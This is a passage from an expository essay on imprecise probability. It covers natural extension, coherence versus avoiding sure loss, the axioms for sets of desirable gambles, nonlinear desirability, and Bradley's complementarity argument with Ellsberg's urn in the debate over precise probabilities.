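| Buy the first prize for 5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
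| Buy the second prize for 4,000 | −4,000 | +1,000 | +5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for 6,000 | +6,000 | +1,000 | −3,000 |
| Sell the second prize for 5,000 | +5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

None of the three transactions Jack has named loses money on red, so no combination of them can be a sure loss. But selling the second prize for 5,000 is never worse than buying the first prize for 5,000, and on black it is 1,000 euros better. Since Jack accepts the purchase, he should also accept the sale. The natural extension therefore lowers his selling price for the second prize from 6,000 to 5,000 and keeps his two buying prices the same. The selling price goes no lower because an urn with only red balls is consistent with all his purchases and makes the second prize worth exactly 5,000.

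The host now offers a third prize, worth 2,000 euros on green, 3,000 on red and 4,000 on black. Without further information, Jack could safely pay only 2,000, but his buying prices for the first two prizes imply that he should be willing to pay more. At his buying price, a fifth of the second prize costs 800 euros and gives him a net −800 on green, +200 on red and +1,000 on black. Buying the third prize for 2,800 gives him −800, +200 and +1,200, which is at least as good on every color. He should therefore be willing to pay any price below 2,800.

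To see that Jack need not pay more than 2,800 for the third prize, suppose he also knows that the urn holds ten balls. Twelve mixtures of colours are then compatible with his two buying prices. One has two green balls, eight red and no black, which gives the third prize an expected value of 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 3,000 = 2,800. The price therefore can't be higher than 2,800, and the fifth of the second prize shows that it can't be lower. The upper bound holds whatever the number of balls, since the same proportions belong to Jack's credal set anyway.

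Miranda gives another example, with four outcomes, in which the best package is not the obvious one. One gamble pays 5, 2, −5 and −10 and has a buying price of 2. A second pays 2, −2, 0 and 5 and has a buying price of 0. A third pays 7, 4, −5 and 0, which is always at least as much as the first two together, and this suggests a price of 2. Its natural extension is 3.4, which comes from a package of 1.2 units of the first gamble and none of the second. Extending prices to new gambles in stages, in any order, gives the same result as extending them all at once.

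### Repairing a set of prices

The natural extension never lowers a stated buying price. An incoherent reasoner that avoids sure loss can therefore become coherent without withdrawing any purchase it has accepted. It has only to accept some more. In the three-ticket example it raises 0.4 to 0.6, and Jack becomes willing to sell at prices between 5,000 and 6,000. (Lowering a selling price means accepting more sales, just as raising a buying price means accepting more purchases.)

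Natural extension cannot repair a sure loss. The formula then gives every gamble an infinite price, and the credal set is empty, so there are no probabilities from which to calculate better prices. Raising prices can only make the loss worse, so the reasoner has to lower some of them, and its prices do not determine which ones or by how much. With three pair tickets at 0.7, it could lower one to 0.6 and keep the other two, or lower all three to 2/3. Pelessoni and Vicig's smallest uniform reduction is one way to choose. They obtain it from a variant of the natural extension in which the stakes must add up to 1, so that the opponent cannot make the loss arbitrarily large. This method gives a definite answer, but it treats every price as equally doubtful, and a reasoner may have good reason to trust some of its prices more than others.

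The asymmetry depends on how we interpret a refusal. Jack said he would sell the second prize for more than 6,000 euros "but not for less". In Walley's theory, this last phrase means only that Jack has not committed to selling for less, and he can still do so later. Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, let a reasoner reject an offer outright, which differs from leaving it unresolved. If Jack rejects a sale at 5,500, his purchase of the first prize commits him to a transaction he has rejected. This is inconsistent in their framework, so he has to withdraw either the purchase or the rejection.

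Even when no rejection rules it out, natural extension is only one way to repair incoherence. A reasoner that learns it is committed to paying 0.6 for "a or b" may find that price absurd, decide that 0.3 was too much to pay for a, and restore coherence by lowering that price instead. A reasoner that is incoherent but avoids sure loss can keep all its commitments to buy, whereas one facing a sure loss must give up or revise at least one.

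### The parallel with logic

The tutorial slides *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models* compare avoiding sure loss to logical consistency, which means not holding contradictory beliefs, and coherence to logical closure, which means recognizing what one's beliefs imply. They describe a sure loss as harm that the reasoner does to itself, and incoherence as not being fully aware of what its own betting rates imply.

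| Logic | Prices |
|---|---|
| Set of accepted sentences | List of buying prices |
| Consistent | Avoids sure loss |
| Consistent and deductively closed | Coherent |
| Deductive closure | Natural extension |
| Complete theory | Linear prevision |

A set of sentences is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from it. A complete theory is a consistent set that contains either each sentence or its negation, so nothing more can be added without contradiction. Linear previsions correspond to complete theories, because raising any of their prices would create a sure loss. The logical counterpart of the lower envelope theorem is that a consistent, deductively closed set contains exactly the sentences that belong to every complete theory extending it, just as a coherent price is the lowest price given by any linear prevision in the credal set.

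Gert de Cooman turned the comparison into a general theory of what he calls belief models. As Coussement and colleagues summarise it, the theory starts from a collection of possible belief states, ordered by how much each commits the reasoner to. Some of these states are coherent. What any group of coherent states has in common must also be a coherent state, and no coherent state may contain all the others. A state is consistent if some coherent state includes it, and its closure is then the least committal coherent state that does so. The closure of an inconsistent state is a special state that represents contradiction. A state is coherent when it is consistent and equal to its own closure. *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) defines consistency and natural extension in the same way for a reasoner described by which options they reject from each set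 of options.

Deduction is a special case of natural extension. Suppose a reasoner expresses full belief in a sentence by pricing a ticket on it at 1. From "the ball is not black" and "the ball is not green", it should infer that the ball is red. The two tickets cost 2 and pay 2 on red and 1 on black or green. This is equivalent to a guaranteed 1 plus a ticket on red, so the natural extension prices the ticket on red at 1. If the reasoner also accepts "the ball is not red", the three tickets cost 3 and always pay 2, so the contradictory beliefs lead to a sure loss. Coussement and colleagues prove the general result for classical propositional logic.

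The parallel weakens when beliefs are less than certain. In logic, two accepted sentences imply their conjunction, but if a reasoner prices tickets on A and on B at 0.9 each, the natural extension supports a price of only 0.8 for "A and B". With ten such sentences and nothing known about how they are related, the price of the conjunction can be 0, so a coherent reasoner can be fairly confident of each sentence and still refuse to pay anything for a ticket on all of them.

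A valid deduction from true premises gives a true conclusion, whatever anyone wants or accepts. Natural extension instead derives an acceptable transaction from other acceptable ones, and it relies on linear utility and the package principle. Someone who would buy either a ticket on a or a ticket on b alone, but refuses to hold both, can reject the inference to a price of 0.6 without contradiction.

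Complete theories also differ from linear previsions because the actual outcome makes one complete theory true, so a reasoner with an incomplete theory has left open some question that has an answer. A correct linear prevision need not exist, so a coherent reasoner without exact prices has not necessarily missed anything. The analogy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer exact prices.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed a standard set of axioms for how beliefs should change in response to new information. Two of these require that, when the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the reasoner simply adds it and draws the consequences. Coussement and colleagues show that both axioms can fail for imprecise models, because learning that an event has occurred can make some prices less precise. All the axioms hold in the special case of propositional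 logic.

If the parallel with logic holds for the basic definitions, incoherence is a milder fault than incurring a sure loss. Nobody calls a mathematician irrational for accepting axioms without knowing every theorem that follows from them. That excuse is weaker for someone with a short list of prices, who can easily calculate what they imply with a linear program. It is weaker still for a reasoner that has seen the implied price and keeps the old one without revising anything else.

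### Acyclic and transitive preference

We can also express the gap between the two standards in terms of preferences. Walley links the two by a simple rule, on which a reasoner prefers X to Y if it finds the difference X − Y desirable, and so would exchange Y for X. Consider three positions open to the reasoner with prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4:

- a ticket on "a or b", bought at 0.50;
- a ticket on a and a ticket on b, bought at 0.29 each;
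- nothing.

The reasoner prefers the single ticket at 0.50 to the two separate tickets at 0.29 each, because the payoff is the same and the total price is 0.08 lower. It prefers buying the two separate tickets to buying nothing, because it is committed to paying 0.29 for each. If its preferences were transitive, it would prefer buying the single ticket at 0.50 to buying nothing. But its stated buying price for that ticket is 0.40, so it has no such preference.

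These preferences do not form a cycle either. They would form one if the reasoner also preferred nothing to the single ticket at 0.50, which means being willing to sell "a or b" at 0.50. The second reasoner is willing to do so, and an opponent can exploit this. The second reasoner starts with nothing and buys the two tickets for 0.58. It then pays a fee of almost 0.08 to have the single ticket at 0.50 instead, and finally sells that ticket for 0.50. It holds nothing again and has lost the fee. Charging nearly 0.30 for each separate ticket allows a larger fee and brings the loss close to the 0.1 in the table. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump, and *Money-Pump Arguments* begins with the case for acyclic preferences.

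In general, a reasoner avoids sure loss exactly when its preferences contain no cycles. Here, the reasoner prefers X to Y if exchanging Y for X either gains at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome or is equivalent to a package of purchases below its stated prices. Any sure loss produces a two-step cycle. The reasoner prefers the losing package to nothing because it accepts each purchase, and it prefers nothing to the package because nothing is better in every outcome. Conversely, any cycle produces a sure loss. The exchanges in a cycle add up to zero, so if some of them are sure gains, the packages must add up to a sure loss. If all of them are packages, their total is zero at prices below the stated ones, so it would be negative at the stated prices.

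Coherence adds transitivity of preference. Suppose a coherent reasoner has prices on all gambles, and L(X − Y) and L(Y − Z) are both positive, so the reasoner prefers X to Y and Y to Z. By superlinearity, L(X − Z) is at least the sum of these two values, so it is also positive and the reasoner prefers X to Z.

A coherent reasoner may still have no preference between two positions. Once it has raised its buying price for "a or b" to 0.6, it has no preference between buying that ticket at 0.7 and doing nothing, unless it has also stated a selling price. The incoherent reasoner also had no preference between buying the ticket at 0.50 and doing nothing, but two of its other preferences implied one.

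## Sets of desirable gambles, axiom by axiom

Coherence for prices is stated as one long inequality. In *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, de Cooman and Miranda (2014) call the price conditions cumbersome and hard to break into intuitive parts, and start instead from the set of gambles that a reasoner would accept. The rules for such a set are short and separate, so we can drop them one at a time and ask whether anyone could then profit.

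### Accepting a gamble

A gamble is desirable to a reasoner that would accept it if offered. In de Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2009), in *Exchangeability and Sets of Desirable Gambles*, accepting f means that the reasoner's capital changes by f(ω) once the outcome ω is known. Any price is already part of the gamble, so buying f for μ means accepting f − μ. The set D of desirable gambles therefore fixes both prices:

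A set of desirable gambles D determines a lower prevision L(f) = sup { μ : f − μ is in D } and an upper prevision U(f) = inf { μ : μ − f is in D } for each gamble f.

The prices do not determine the set, because L(f) is a supremum and the reasoner may or may not be willing to pay exactly that amount. Walley thought this mattered when a reasoner compares gambles whose difference has a price of zero, and when it learns that an event with a lower probability of zero has occurred.

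He gives the example of a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For instance, someone might place the coin so that it always shows the opposite face. A gamble that pays 2 on two heads, −1 on two tails and 0 otherwise has a lower prevision of 0, because the two tosses may be certain to differ. One reasoner accepts any gamble whose payoffs on the two matching outcomes add up to more than zero and whose payoffs on the two mixed outcomes add up to at least zero. A second reasoner requires both sums to exceed zero, unless the gamble cannot lose and might win. They agree on every price, but only the first accepts the gamble above. If they then learn that the tosses matched, the first gives two heads a probability of exactly 1/2, while the second gives it a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, a difference that could not have been predicted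 from their earlier prices.

Walley still considered lower previsions adequate for the great majority of applications in which only the probabilities are uncertain.

### Five axioms

Authors state the axioms in slightly different forms. The form closest to prices is Walley's 1991 version for "almost-desirable" gambles:

1. **No sure loss.** If sup f < 0, then f is not in D.
2. **Sure gains.** If inf f > 0, then f is in D.
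3. **Scaling.** If f is in D and λ > 0, then λf is in D.
4. **Addition.** If f and g are in D, then f + g is in D.
5. **Closure.** If f + ε is in D for every ε > 0, then f is in D.

Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, justifies the scaling axiom by saying that a change in the units of utility should not affect whether a gamble is desirable. The addition axiom restates the package principle.

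The axioms for sure gains, scaling and addition correspond, in that order, to the three coherence axioms for prices. The axiom that rules out sure losses keeps the prices finite.

With the closure axiom, a gamble is in D exactly when its lower prevision is at least 0, so the set holds the same information as the prices. The two reasoners in the coin example would then have the same set. Walley's later axioms leave closure out, which lets sets of gambles hold more information than prices. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, compares four versions of the axioms, which differ mainly in how they treat gambles that never lose or never gain.

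### The cone

With two outcomes, we can picture the axioms on a graph. Each gamble is a point, with its payoff on heads on the horizontal axis and its payoff on tails on the vertical axis. Gambles inside the upper right quadrant pay a gain either way, and those inside the lower left quadrant give a loss either way. The first two axioms exclude the inside of the lower left quadrant from the set of desirable gambles and include the inside of the upper right one.

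Scaling means that if the reasoner accepts a point, it also accepts every other point on the ray from the origin through it. Addition means that if it accepts two rays, it also accepts every point between them. The accepted points therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at the origin.

Suppose the reasoner's lower probabilities are 0.4 for heads and 0.3 for tails. Buying the heads ticket at 0.4 corresponds to the point (0.6, −0.4), and buying the tails ticket at 0.3 to the point (−0.3, 0.7). The rays through these points are the edges of the wedge, whose angle is about 147 degrees. The credal set contains every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.7, because these are the probabilities that give no point in the wedge a negative expectation.

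A reasoner that knows nothing about the coin accepts only the upper right quadrant, a wedge of 90 degrees. Higher buying prices push the edges outwards. If the two prices add up to 1, the wedge is a half-plane. If each is 0.6, the edges pass through (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4), which add up to (−0.2, −0.2), the sure loss from the rain example. The wedge is now wider than 180 degrees, so scaling and adding accepted gambles produces every point on the sheet.

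### Lists that are not closed

No one writes down an infinite cone. A reasoner usually names a few gambles that it accepts, and this list will not satisfy the axioms as it stands. We therefore say that a list avoids sure loss if no positive combination of its members is uniformly negative, that is, if

sup { λ₁f₁(ω) + … + λₙfₙ(ω) } ≥ 0

for all gambles f₁, …, fₙ on the list and all positive stakes. For a list of purchases at stated prices, this is the earlier condition on lower previsions.

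Adding all the gambles that cannot lose to a list does not change whether it avoids sure loss. As Quaeghebeur notes, the natural extension of a list avoids sure loss exactly when the positive combinations of its members do. If a combination still loses everywhere after we add a gamble that cannot lose, it must also lose everywhere without that gamble.

A set of gambles can lead to a sure loss even if no single gamble in it does. Suppose a reasoner accepts (−3, 2) and (1, −1). Neither is a sure loss, and neither is their sum, (−2, 1), which wins on tails. But two of the first and five of the second give (−1, −1), a loss on both heads and tails. An opponent can reach this total by raising the stakes or by repeating the same offers.

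### What a bettor could take

To test an axiom, we need a reasoner that breaks it but satisfies the other four. In the examples below, each pair again gives the payoffs on heads and tails.

| Axiom broken | What the reasoner accepts | What a bettor can take |
|---|---|---|
| No sure loss | Every gamble | Any amount |
| Sure gains | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scaling | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−2, 2) and so on, and anything at least as good as one of these | Nothing |
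| Addition | Any multiple of (0.4, −0.6) or of (−0.6, 0.4), and anything at least as good as one of these | Nothing from a single contract |
| Closure | Gambles with a positive expectation on a fair coin | Nothing |

The first row is extreme because, as with prices, a reasoner that accepts one sure loss and keeps the other axioms must accept every gamble. Real reasoners that face a sure loss rarely go that far. They have accepted a few gambles without working out the consequences, so they break the addition axiom too.

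The other four axioms all require the reasoner to accept something, so the reasoner violates them by refusing. Refusing leaves its capital unchanged. A reasoner that accepts nothing turns down even a free gift of 100, but it loses nothing it already had. The section on missed sure gains discusses whether forgoing the gift is itself a fault.

Coherence depends on the sure-gains axiom. Natural extension raised the price of "a or b" to 0.6 because a reasoner that accepts a package must also accept anything that pays more. That rule follows from the addition and sure-gains axioms together. A reasoner that rejects the sure-gains axiom can leave its price at 0.4, and no opponent can punish it for doing so.

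The scaling example is slightly adapted from *Nonlinear Desirability Theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022). The reasoner is willing to stake 1 on tails at even odds but not to stake one half, perhaps because it considers small bets not worth the trouble. This is odd, but every gamble it accepts has non-negative expected value if the coin is fair, so no combination of them can be a sure loss.

### Sure loss and partial loss

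Violating closure does a reasoner no harm, but satisfying it can require accepting a gamble that can lose and cannot gain. Suppose a reasoner is certain of heads and will pay any price below 1 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. Under closure, it must also be willing to pay exactly 1. Buying the ticket at that price is the gamble (0, −1), which breaks even on heads and loses 1 on tails.

This is a partial loss, meaning that it never gains and it loses in at least one outcome. It is not a sure loss, because its best payoff is 0. In the picture it lies on the edge of the lower left quadrant, and the first axiom does not exclude that edge. Walley's later version of the axioms does. De Cooman and Miranda also exclude the zero gamble, since they read "desirable" as strictly better than doing nothing.

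A bettor can guarantee a profit only if the other party accepts a sure loss. If the other party accepts only (0, −1), the bettor gains 1 on tails and nothing on heads. Larger stakes don't help, because every multiple still pays 0 on heads. The other party would also have to accept a partial loss on heads, such as (−1, 0), which combines with the first to make the sure loss (−1, −1).

The result that one probability is enough also has a version for partial loss. De Cooman and Miranda show that, with finitely many outcomes and a finite list of gambles, no positive combination of the gambles is zero or a partial loss if and only if some probability gives every outcome a positive chance and every gamble on the list a positive expectation. For avoiding sure loss, the probability may give some outcomes zero chance, and the expectations need only be non-negative.

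A reasoner that avoids sure loss can therefore suffer a partial loss only in outcomes that every probability in its credal set rules out. Each of these probabilities gives the package an expectation of at least zero, and the package never gains, so the outcomes in which it loses must have probability zero. The reasoner thus believes it has given nothing away. A bettor who thinks tails is possible will expect to profit from the free ticket, but that expectation depends on the bettor's opinion about tails.

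With infinitely many outcomes, some gambles fall in between, such as the earlier one that loses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the first axiom excludes such everywhere-negative gambles. Someone who takes the other side of this gamble is certain to profit if they have no costs, but might not if they pay even a small fee to bet.

### Holding one bet and taking another

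The reasoner in the addition row will buy a heads ticket at 0.6 or a tails ticket at 0.6, but it will refuse both as a single contract at 1.2. To make the 0.2 profit, an opponent has to sell the tickets one after the other, and the second sale succeeds only if the reasoner still wants the tails ticket once it holds the heads ticket.

The exploitation argument requires that a reasoner accept each bet while holding the others, whereas the addition axiom requires that they judge the whole package desirable as a single offer. These requirements differ because a person can acquire, one at a time, bets that they would have refused as a package.

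De Cooman and Quaeghebeur describe acceptance as a change in capital, without mentioning what the reasoner already holds, which makes the gap easy to miss. If the same set D describes the reasoner before and after each trade, it will accept the tails ticket whatever bets it already holds, and the loss follows. But a reasoner could keep a record of its bets and turn down any trade that would complete a sure loss. It would still have two buying prices that no probability can satisfy, but nobody could use them to guarantee it a loss.

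The argument therefore supports the claim that if gambles on a reasoner's list combine into a sure loss, and the reasoner accepts each gamble regardless of what it already holds, an opponent who finds the combination can take money from it. The argument cannot also prove the addition axiom, because the opponent builds the loss by adding gambles, and anyone who rejects the axiom can reject that step. The scaling axiom has a similar problem, although an opponent can often repeat an offer instead of raising the stakes.

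This matters less for an agent that trades with many parties or through many separate processes. Such an agent may be unable in practice to check each new bet against all the others, in which case its decision to accept a bet will not depend on the bets it already holds.

### Limited wealth and non-linear utility

People can also have good reasons to violate the addition axiom. Someone with finite wealth cannot accept every multiple of a bet that might lose, so scaling fails for large stakes. Addition fails too, because adding the bet to itself enough times produces the same large stakes. Miranda lists the assumption of linear utility among the drawbacks of the whole approach because it does not always hold.

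Suppose a reasoner has 100 euros and logarithmic utility. It then ranks bets on a fair coin by the product of the two possible final fortunes. Doing nothing scores 100 × 100 = 10,000. A bet that wins 60 euros or loses 35 scores 160 × 65 = 10,400, so the reasoner accepts it. Doubling the stakes lowers the score to 220 × 30 = 6,600, so the reasoner refuses the doubled bet.

The reasoner also refuses if the opponent offers the two halves in turn, because once it holds the first bet, accepting the second would lower its score from 10,400 to 6,600. As long as the reasoner considers its total fortune every time, each trade it accepts raises its expected utility, so no series of such trades can end in a sure loss, even though the reasoner violates the scaling and addition axioms.

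One reply is to keep the stakes small. At a hundredth of the size, the doubled bet wins 1.20 or loses 0.70, which scores about 10,049, and the reasoner accepts. Almost any smooth utility function is nearly linear over small amounts, and reducing the stakes does not remove a sure loss. Limited wealth is therefore a poor excuse for someone whose small bets already add up to a sure loss. But this reply does not show that the axioms hold for large bets.

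The other, usual reply is to measure payoffs in utility, but then addition no longer describes the result of accepting two bets in euros. For the reasoner above, winning 60 euros adds 0.47 units of utility, but winning 120 adds only 0.79, which is less than twice 0.47 (0.94).

### Nonlinear desirability

Miranda and Zaffalon keep the payoffs in money and give up linearity. They are motivated partly by a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, in which people commonly choose between lotteries in ways that expected utility theory cannot account for. They trace the problem to the linear scale built into the standard foundations and propose replacing that scale to solve it.

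Their theory has three axioms. The reasoner accepts every gamble that cannot lose and might gain. It rejects every gamble that cannot gain. The set of gambles it accepts is closed under some rule κ, which takes accepted gambles and returns every gamble they commit the reasoner to accepting. This third axiom replaces scaling and addition.

The rule κ can be almost any operation that behaves like logical deduction. Its output must include every gamble it started with, adding gambles to the input must not remove any from the output, and applying the rule twice must add nothing new. Anyone who accepts a gamble must also accept every gamble that pays at least as much. The standard theory is the special case in which κ returns all positive combinations of the gambles it is given. A list avoids sure loss if adding all the gambles that cannot lose and might gain, and then applying κ, produces no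 uniformly negative gamble.

A non-linear utility function u, with u(0) = 0, gives another special case. Two gambles f and g then combine into

u⁻¹( u(f) + u(g) ),

the amount of money whose utility equals the sum of their utilities. In general, though, κ need not split into a probability and a utility. Prices then reflect uncertainty and the value of money together, and one cannot simply read a reasoner's beliefs from them.

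The theory answers the objection from non-linear utility, but it allows a coherent reasoner to lose money for certain. Suppose a reasoner counts gains double and believes a coin is fair. It accepts (1, −1.5), which is worth 2 or −1.5 to it, and also (−1.5, 1). Its rule combines the two bets into a utility of 0.5 on either outcome, equivalent to a gain of 0.25, and its set is coherent in Miranda and Zaffalon's sense. In money, however, the bets add up to (−0.5, −0.5). An opponent who can get the reasoner to hold both collects 0.5 for certain, because the opponent settles in money and not by the reasoner's rule.

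The choice of κ determines how much the theory forbids. The weakest rule allowed returns only gambles that pay at least as much as one already accepted. It doesn't add gambles together, so a reasoner that buys tickets on rain and on no rain at 0.6 each avoids sure loss. Under the same rule, a coherent reasoner can accept every gamble that might win something, including one that wins 0.01 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails, and another that wins 0.01 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads.

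## Precise probability as a further demand

A coherent reasoner has drawn every consequence of its own prices, but it may still buy a gamble at one price and sell it only at a higher one. Jack's prices of 5,000 and 10,000 euros for a draw from an urn with no black balls, for example, were coherent. Precision requires the two prices to be equal for every gamble, so an argument for exact probabilities needs a further premise. In the classical Dutch book argument, that premise is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of a bet.

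### Fair prices

Walley proved that a set of fair prices is coherent exactly when it avoids sure loss. Nakharutai and colleagues state the theorem for a set of prices in which each gamble has the same buying and selling price and its negative is also priced. If P(f) is the fair price of a gamble f, its selling price is −P(−f), so equal buying and selling prices mean that P(−f) = −P(f).

Since coherence always implies avoiding sure loss, only the other direction needs a proof. It turns on the extra term in the coherence condition, −m[f₀ − P(f₀)]. With fair prices,

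−m[f₀ − P(f₀)] = m[(−f₀) − P(−f₀)].

The right-hand side is m purchases of −f₀ at its stated price. Every combination in the coherence condition therefore consists of purchases the reasoner already accepts, so the condition for avoiding sure loss covers it.

The earlier prices of 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for "a or b" avoid sure loss as buying prices but not as fair prices.

The credal set gives the same result, because a buying price is a lower bound on a gamble's expectation and a selling price is an upper bound. If the two prices are equal, every probability in the set gives the gamble an expectation equal to that price. A single member is then enough to attain all the stated prices, as the lower envelope theorem requires.

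Corsi and colleagues derive lower probabilities from de Finetti's scheme by allowing the gambler only positive stakes. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, traces the assumption of equal prices to the posting of fair odds, at which the agent is indifferent between betting for and against an event. He notes that bid and ask prices in the stock market often differ. He adds that if an agent posts only bid and ask prices, similar arguments show that the agent is rational exactly when its odds determine lower and upper probabilities. This is correct if "rational" means coherent. But avoiding sure loss requires only a non-empty credal set, and the buying prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 avoid sure loss without being lower probabilities.

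### Four conditions on preference

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, isolates the premise that forces precision. He uses four conditions from an earlier book of Halpern's, which constrain preferences between sets of bets. A bet (X, α) costs α and pays 1 if X occurs. Its complement, (¬X, 1 − α), costs 1 − α and pays 1 if X does not occur. One bet gains exactly what the other loses, so taking the complement amounts to selling a ticket on X at α. If B ≽ C means that B is at least as good as C, the conditions are:

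- Dominance: if B does at least as well as C in every outcome, then B ≽ C, and if B does better in every outcome, the reasoner strictly prefers B.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Complementarity: for every event X and price α, either (X, α) ≽ (¬X, 1 − α) or (¬X, 1 − α) ≽ (X, α).
- Package: if each bet on one list is at least as good as its counterpart on another, the whole of the first list is at least as good as the whole of the second.

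Bradley's formula for Dominance contains only the "at least as well" part, although his prose describes the strict part. The argument needs both, because otherwise a reasoner that was indifferent between all bets, including sure losses, would satisfy all four conditions.

The buying price of X is now the highest α at which buying the ticket is at least as good as selling it, and the selling price is the lowest α at which selling is at least as good as buying. Walley instead compares each trade with doing nothing. Bradley considers the objection that someone may prefer lukewarm to cold coffee but want neither. He replies that the proper comparison is between lukewarm coffee and no lukewarm coffee. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the complement of buying a ticket is selling it, and a person might dislike both. With linear utility, however, the two definitions agree. Switching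 from selling to buying changes the payoff by twice the net gain from buying, and a reasoner that finds the doubled gamble desirable also finds the original desirable.

Suppose a reasoner's buying price for X is 0.2 and its selling price is 0.5. At 0.35 it has no preference between buying and selling, but Complementarity requires one. If the reasoner finds buying at least as good, its buying price is at least 0.35, and if it finds selling at least as good, its selling price is at most 0.35. The same applies at every price in between, so the buying price cannot be below the selling price. Package and Dominance together rule out a buying price above the selling price, so the two prices must be equal.

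The other three conditions allow a gap between buying and selling prices. They make buying prices superadditive and selling prices subadditive. When X and Y exclude each other, the buying price of "X or Y" is at least the sum of the separate buying prices, and its selling price is at most the sum of the separate selling prices. If buying and selling prices are equal, they must therefore be additive, and so they form a probability. Complementarity is enough to force this precision, even though it compares each bet only with its own complement and is much weaker than a requirement to rank all bets.

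### Ellsberg's urn

Bradley tests the condition on a version of a problem from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A reasoner with exact probabilities might assign blue and yellow a probability of 0.35 each, and so prefer betting on yellow to betting on red. Many people prefer to bet on red, although they are indifferent between blue and yellow. No single probability assignment fits both attitudes if they choose by expected value.

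A credal set for this urn gives red a probability of 0.3 and yellow anything from 0 to 0.7, with blue making up the rest. A very cautious reasoner with this set has a buying price of 0 for a ticket on blue and also for a ticket on yellow. Bradley uses this extreme case as an illustration and does not endorse it as the rational response.

A problem arises if Complementarity also applies. Since the reasoner does not prefer to buy a ticket on yellow at 0.1, it must prefer to sell one at that price, which means paying 0.9 for a ticket that wins if the marble is not yellow. The same holds for blue. The reasoner will also pay 0.6 for a ticket against red, because 70 of the 100 marbles are not red.

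| | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket against red, bought at 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Ticket against blue, bought at 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Ticket against yellow, bought at 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The tickets together cost 2.4 and exactly two of them win, so the reasoner loses 0.4 whichever marble comes out. But without Complementarity it would buy only the ticket against red, which has an expected gain of 0.1 under every probability in its credal set. The ticket against yellow has an expected loss of 0.6 if there are 70 yellow marbles and an expected gain of 0.1 if there are none. The reasoner's buying price for that ticket is 0.3, so it refuses to pay 0.9.

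Under complementarity, reluctance to bet on yellow counts as confidence that the marble will not be yellow. Bradley distinguishes the balance of the evidence (how strongly it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). A reasoner that won't bet on yellow because the evidence is against yellow should be willing to bet against it, but one that won't bet because it has little evidence may reasonably refuse both sides.

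### The "dogma of precision"

Walley called the insistence on exact probabilities the "Bayesian dogma of precision". The charge is fair against the Dutch book argument, which assumes that people have exact prices for bets and so cannot show that they should. But defenders of exact probabilities have offered other arguments.

One argument for requiring precise probabilities is that people often have to choose a side. If a reasoner must take one side of every bet at every price, its choices have to fit a probability, or some combination of them will lose for certain. Bradley accepts this but denies that such choices reveal what the reasoner believes. He imagines a reasoner forced to bet only at prices of 0 and 1. To avoid a sure loss, it would have to treat every statement as certainly true or certainly false, but nobody would conclude that it had no intermediate degrees of belief.

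This reply leaves the constraint on forced choices in place. In the urn example, the reasoner can satisfy it by picking one probability from its credal set, such as the one for 35 blue and 35 yellow marbles, and choosing whatever has the highest expected value under that probability. It then buys the blue and yellow tickets at 0.1 instead of selling them, and avoids the sure loss. The probability for 20 blue and 50 yellow marbles would work equally well. Since the reasoner could have picked either, neither has to be its real opinion, and it has no reason to keep using the one it picked once it is free to abstain.

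Indecision differs from indifference in how a reasoner responds to small improvements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A reasoner who is indifferent between buying and selling yellow at 0.35 will want to buy if the price drops to 0.34. The imprecise reasoner still has no preference at 0.34, or at any price down to 0. These different responses count against a behaviourist who might argue that people weakly prefer whatever they pick, so nothing in their behaviour separates indecision from indifference.

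The philosopher Jon Williamson defends single betting prices on other grounds. A person may refuse all bets except at extremely favourable odds, and we then learn little about their beliefs from the refusals, whereas we do learn something from a single price. This makes it hard to infer ignorance from a wide gap, since caution or a dislike of betting would produce the same gap. But this difficulty in measuring beliefs doesn't show that a rational reasoner must have an exact degree of belief. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that a person who names 0.8 because they must name something may have no reason for choosing 0.8. He calls the demand for such a number "false precision", and argues that evidence sometimes obliges a reasoner to have no preference.

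Halpern uses an example from Henry Kyburg to show how much an exact probability can commit someone to. Suppose a reasoner knows nothing about a coin's bias, assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and treats the tosses as independent. The reasoner must then be more than 99.9 per cent sure that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, which is a strong opinion for someone who knows nothing about the coin. A Bayesian can avoid this conclusion by putting a probability distribution over the possible biases, so that the tosses are no longer independent. But that distribution must also be exact, and the reasoner may have no evidence for it either.

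Franz Huber measures how far the evidence fails to support either an event or its negation by subtracting the sum of their lower probabilities from 1. This measure makes the disagreement explicit. It is 1 − (0.3 + 0.7) = 0 for red and 1 − (0 + 0.3) = 0.7 for yellow. Exact probabilities make it 0 for every event, so they cannot represent any such lack of support.

Both sides can treat exact probabilities as an ideal. Defenders of precision think people fall short of it only because they lack computing power or insight into their own minds. Bradley and Kaplan think even a perfect reasoner would need better evidence before adopting exact numbers. The betting argument does not settle this, because the imprecise reasoner in the urn example has coherent prices and no opponent can guarantee a profit from this reasoner. Adam Elga instead argues for sharp probabilities on the ground that an imprecise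 reasoner may pass up a sure gain.

### Dropping Complementarity

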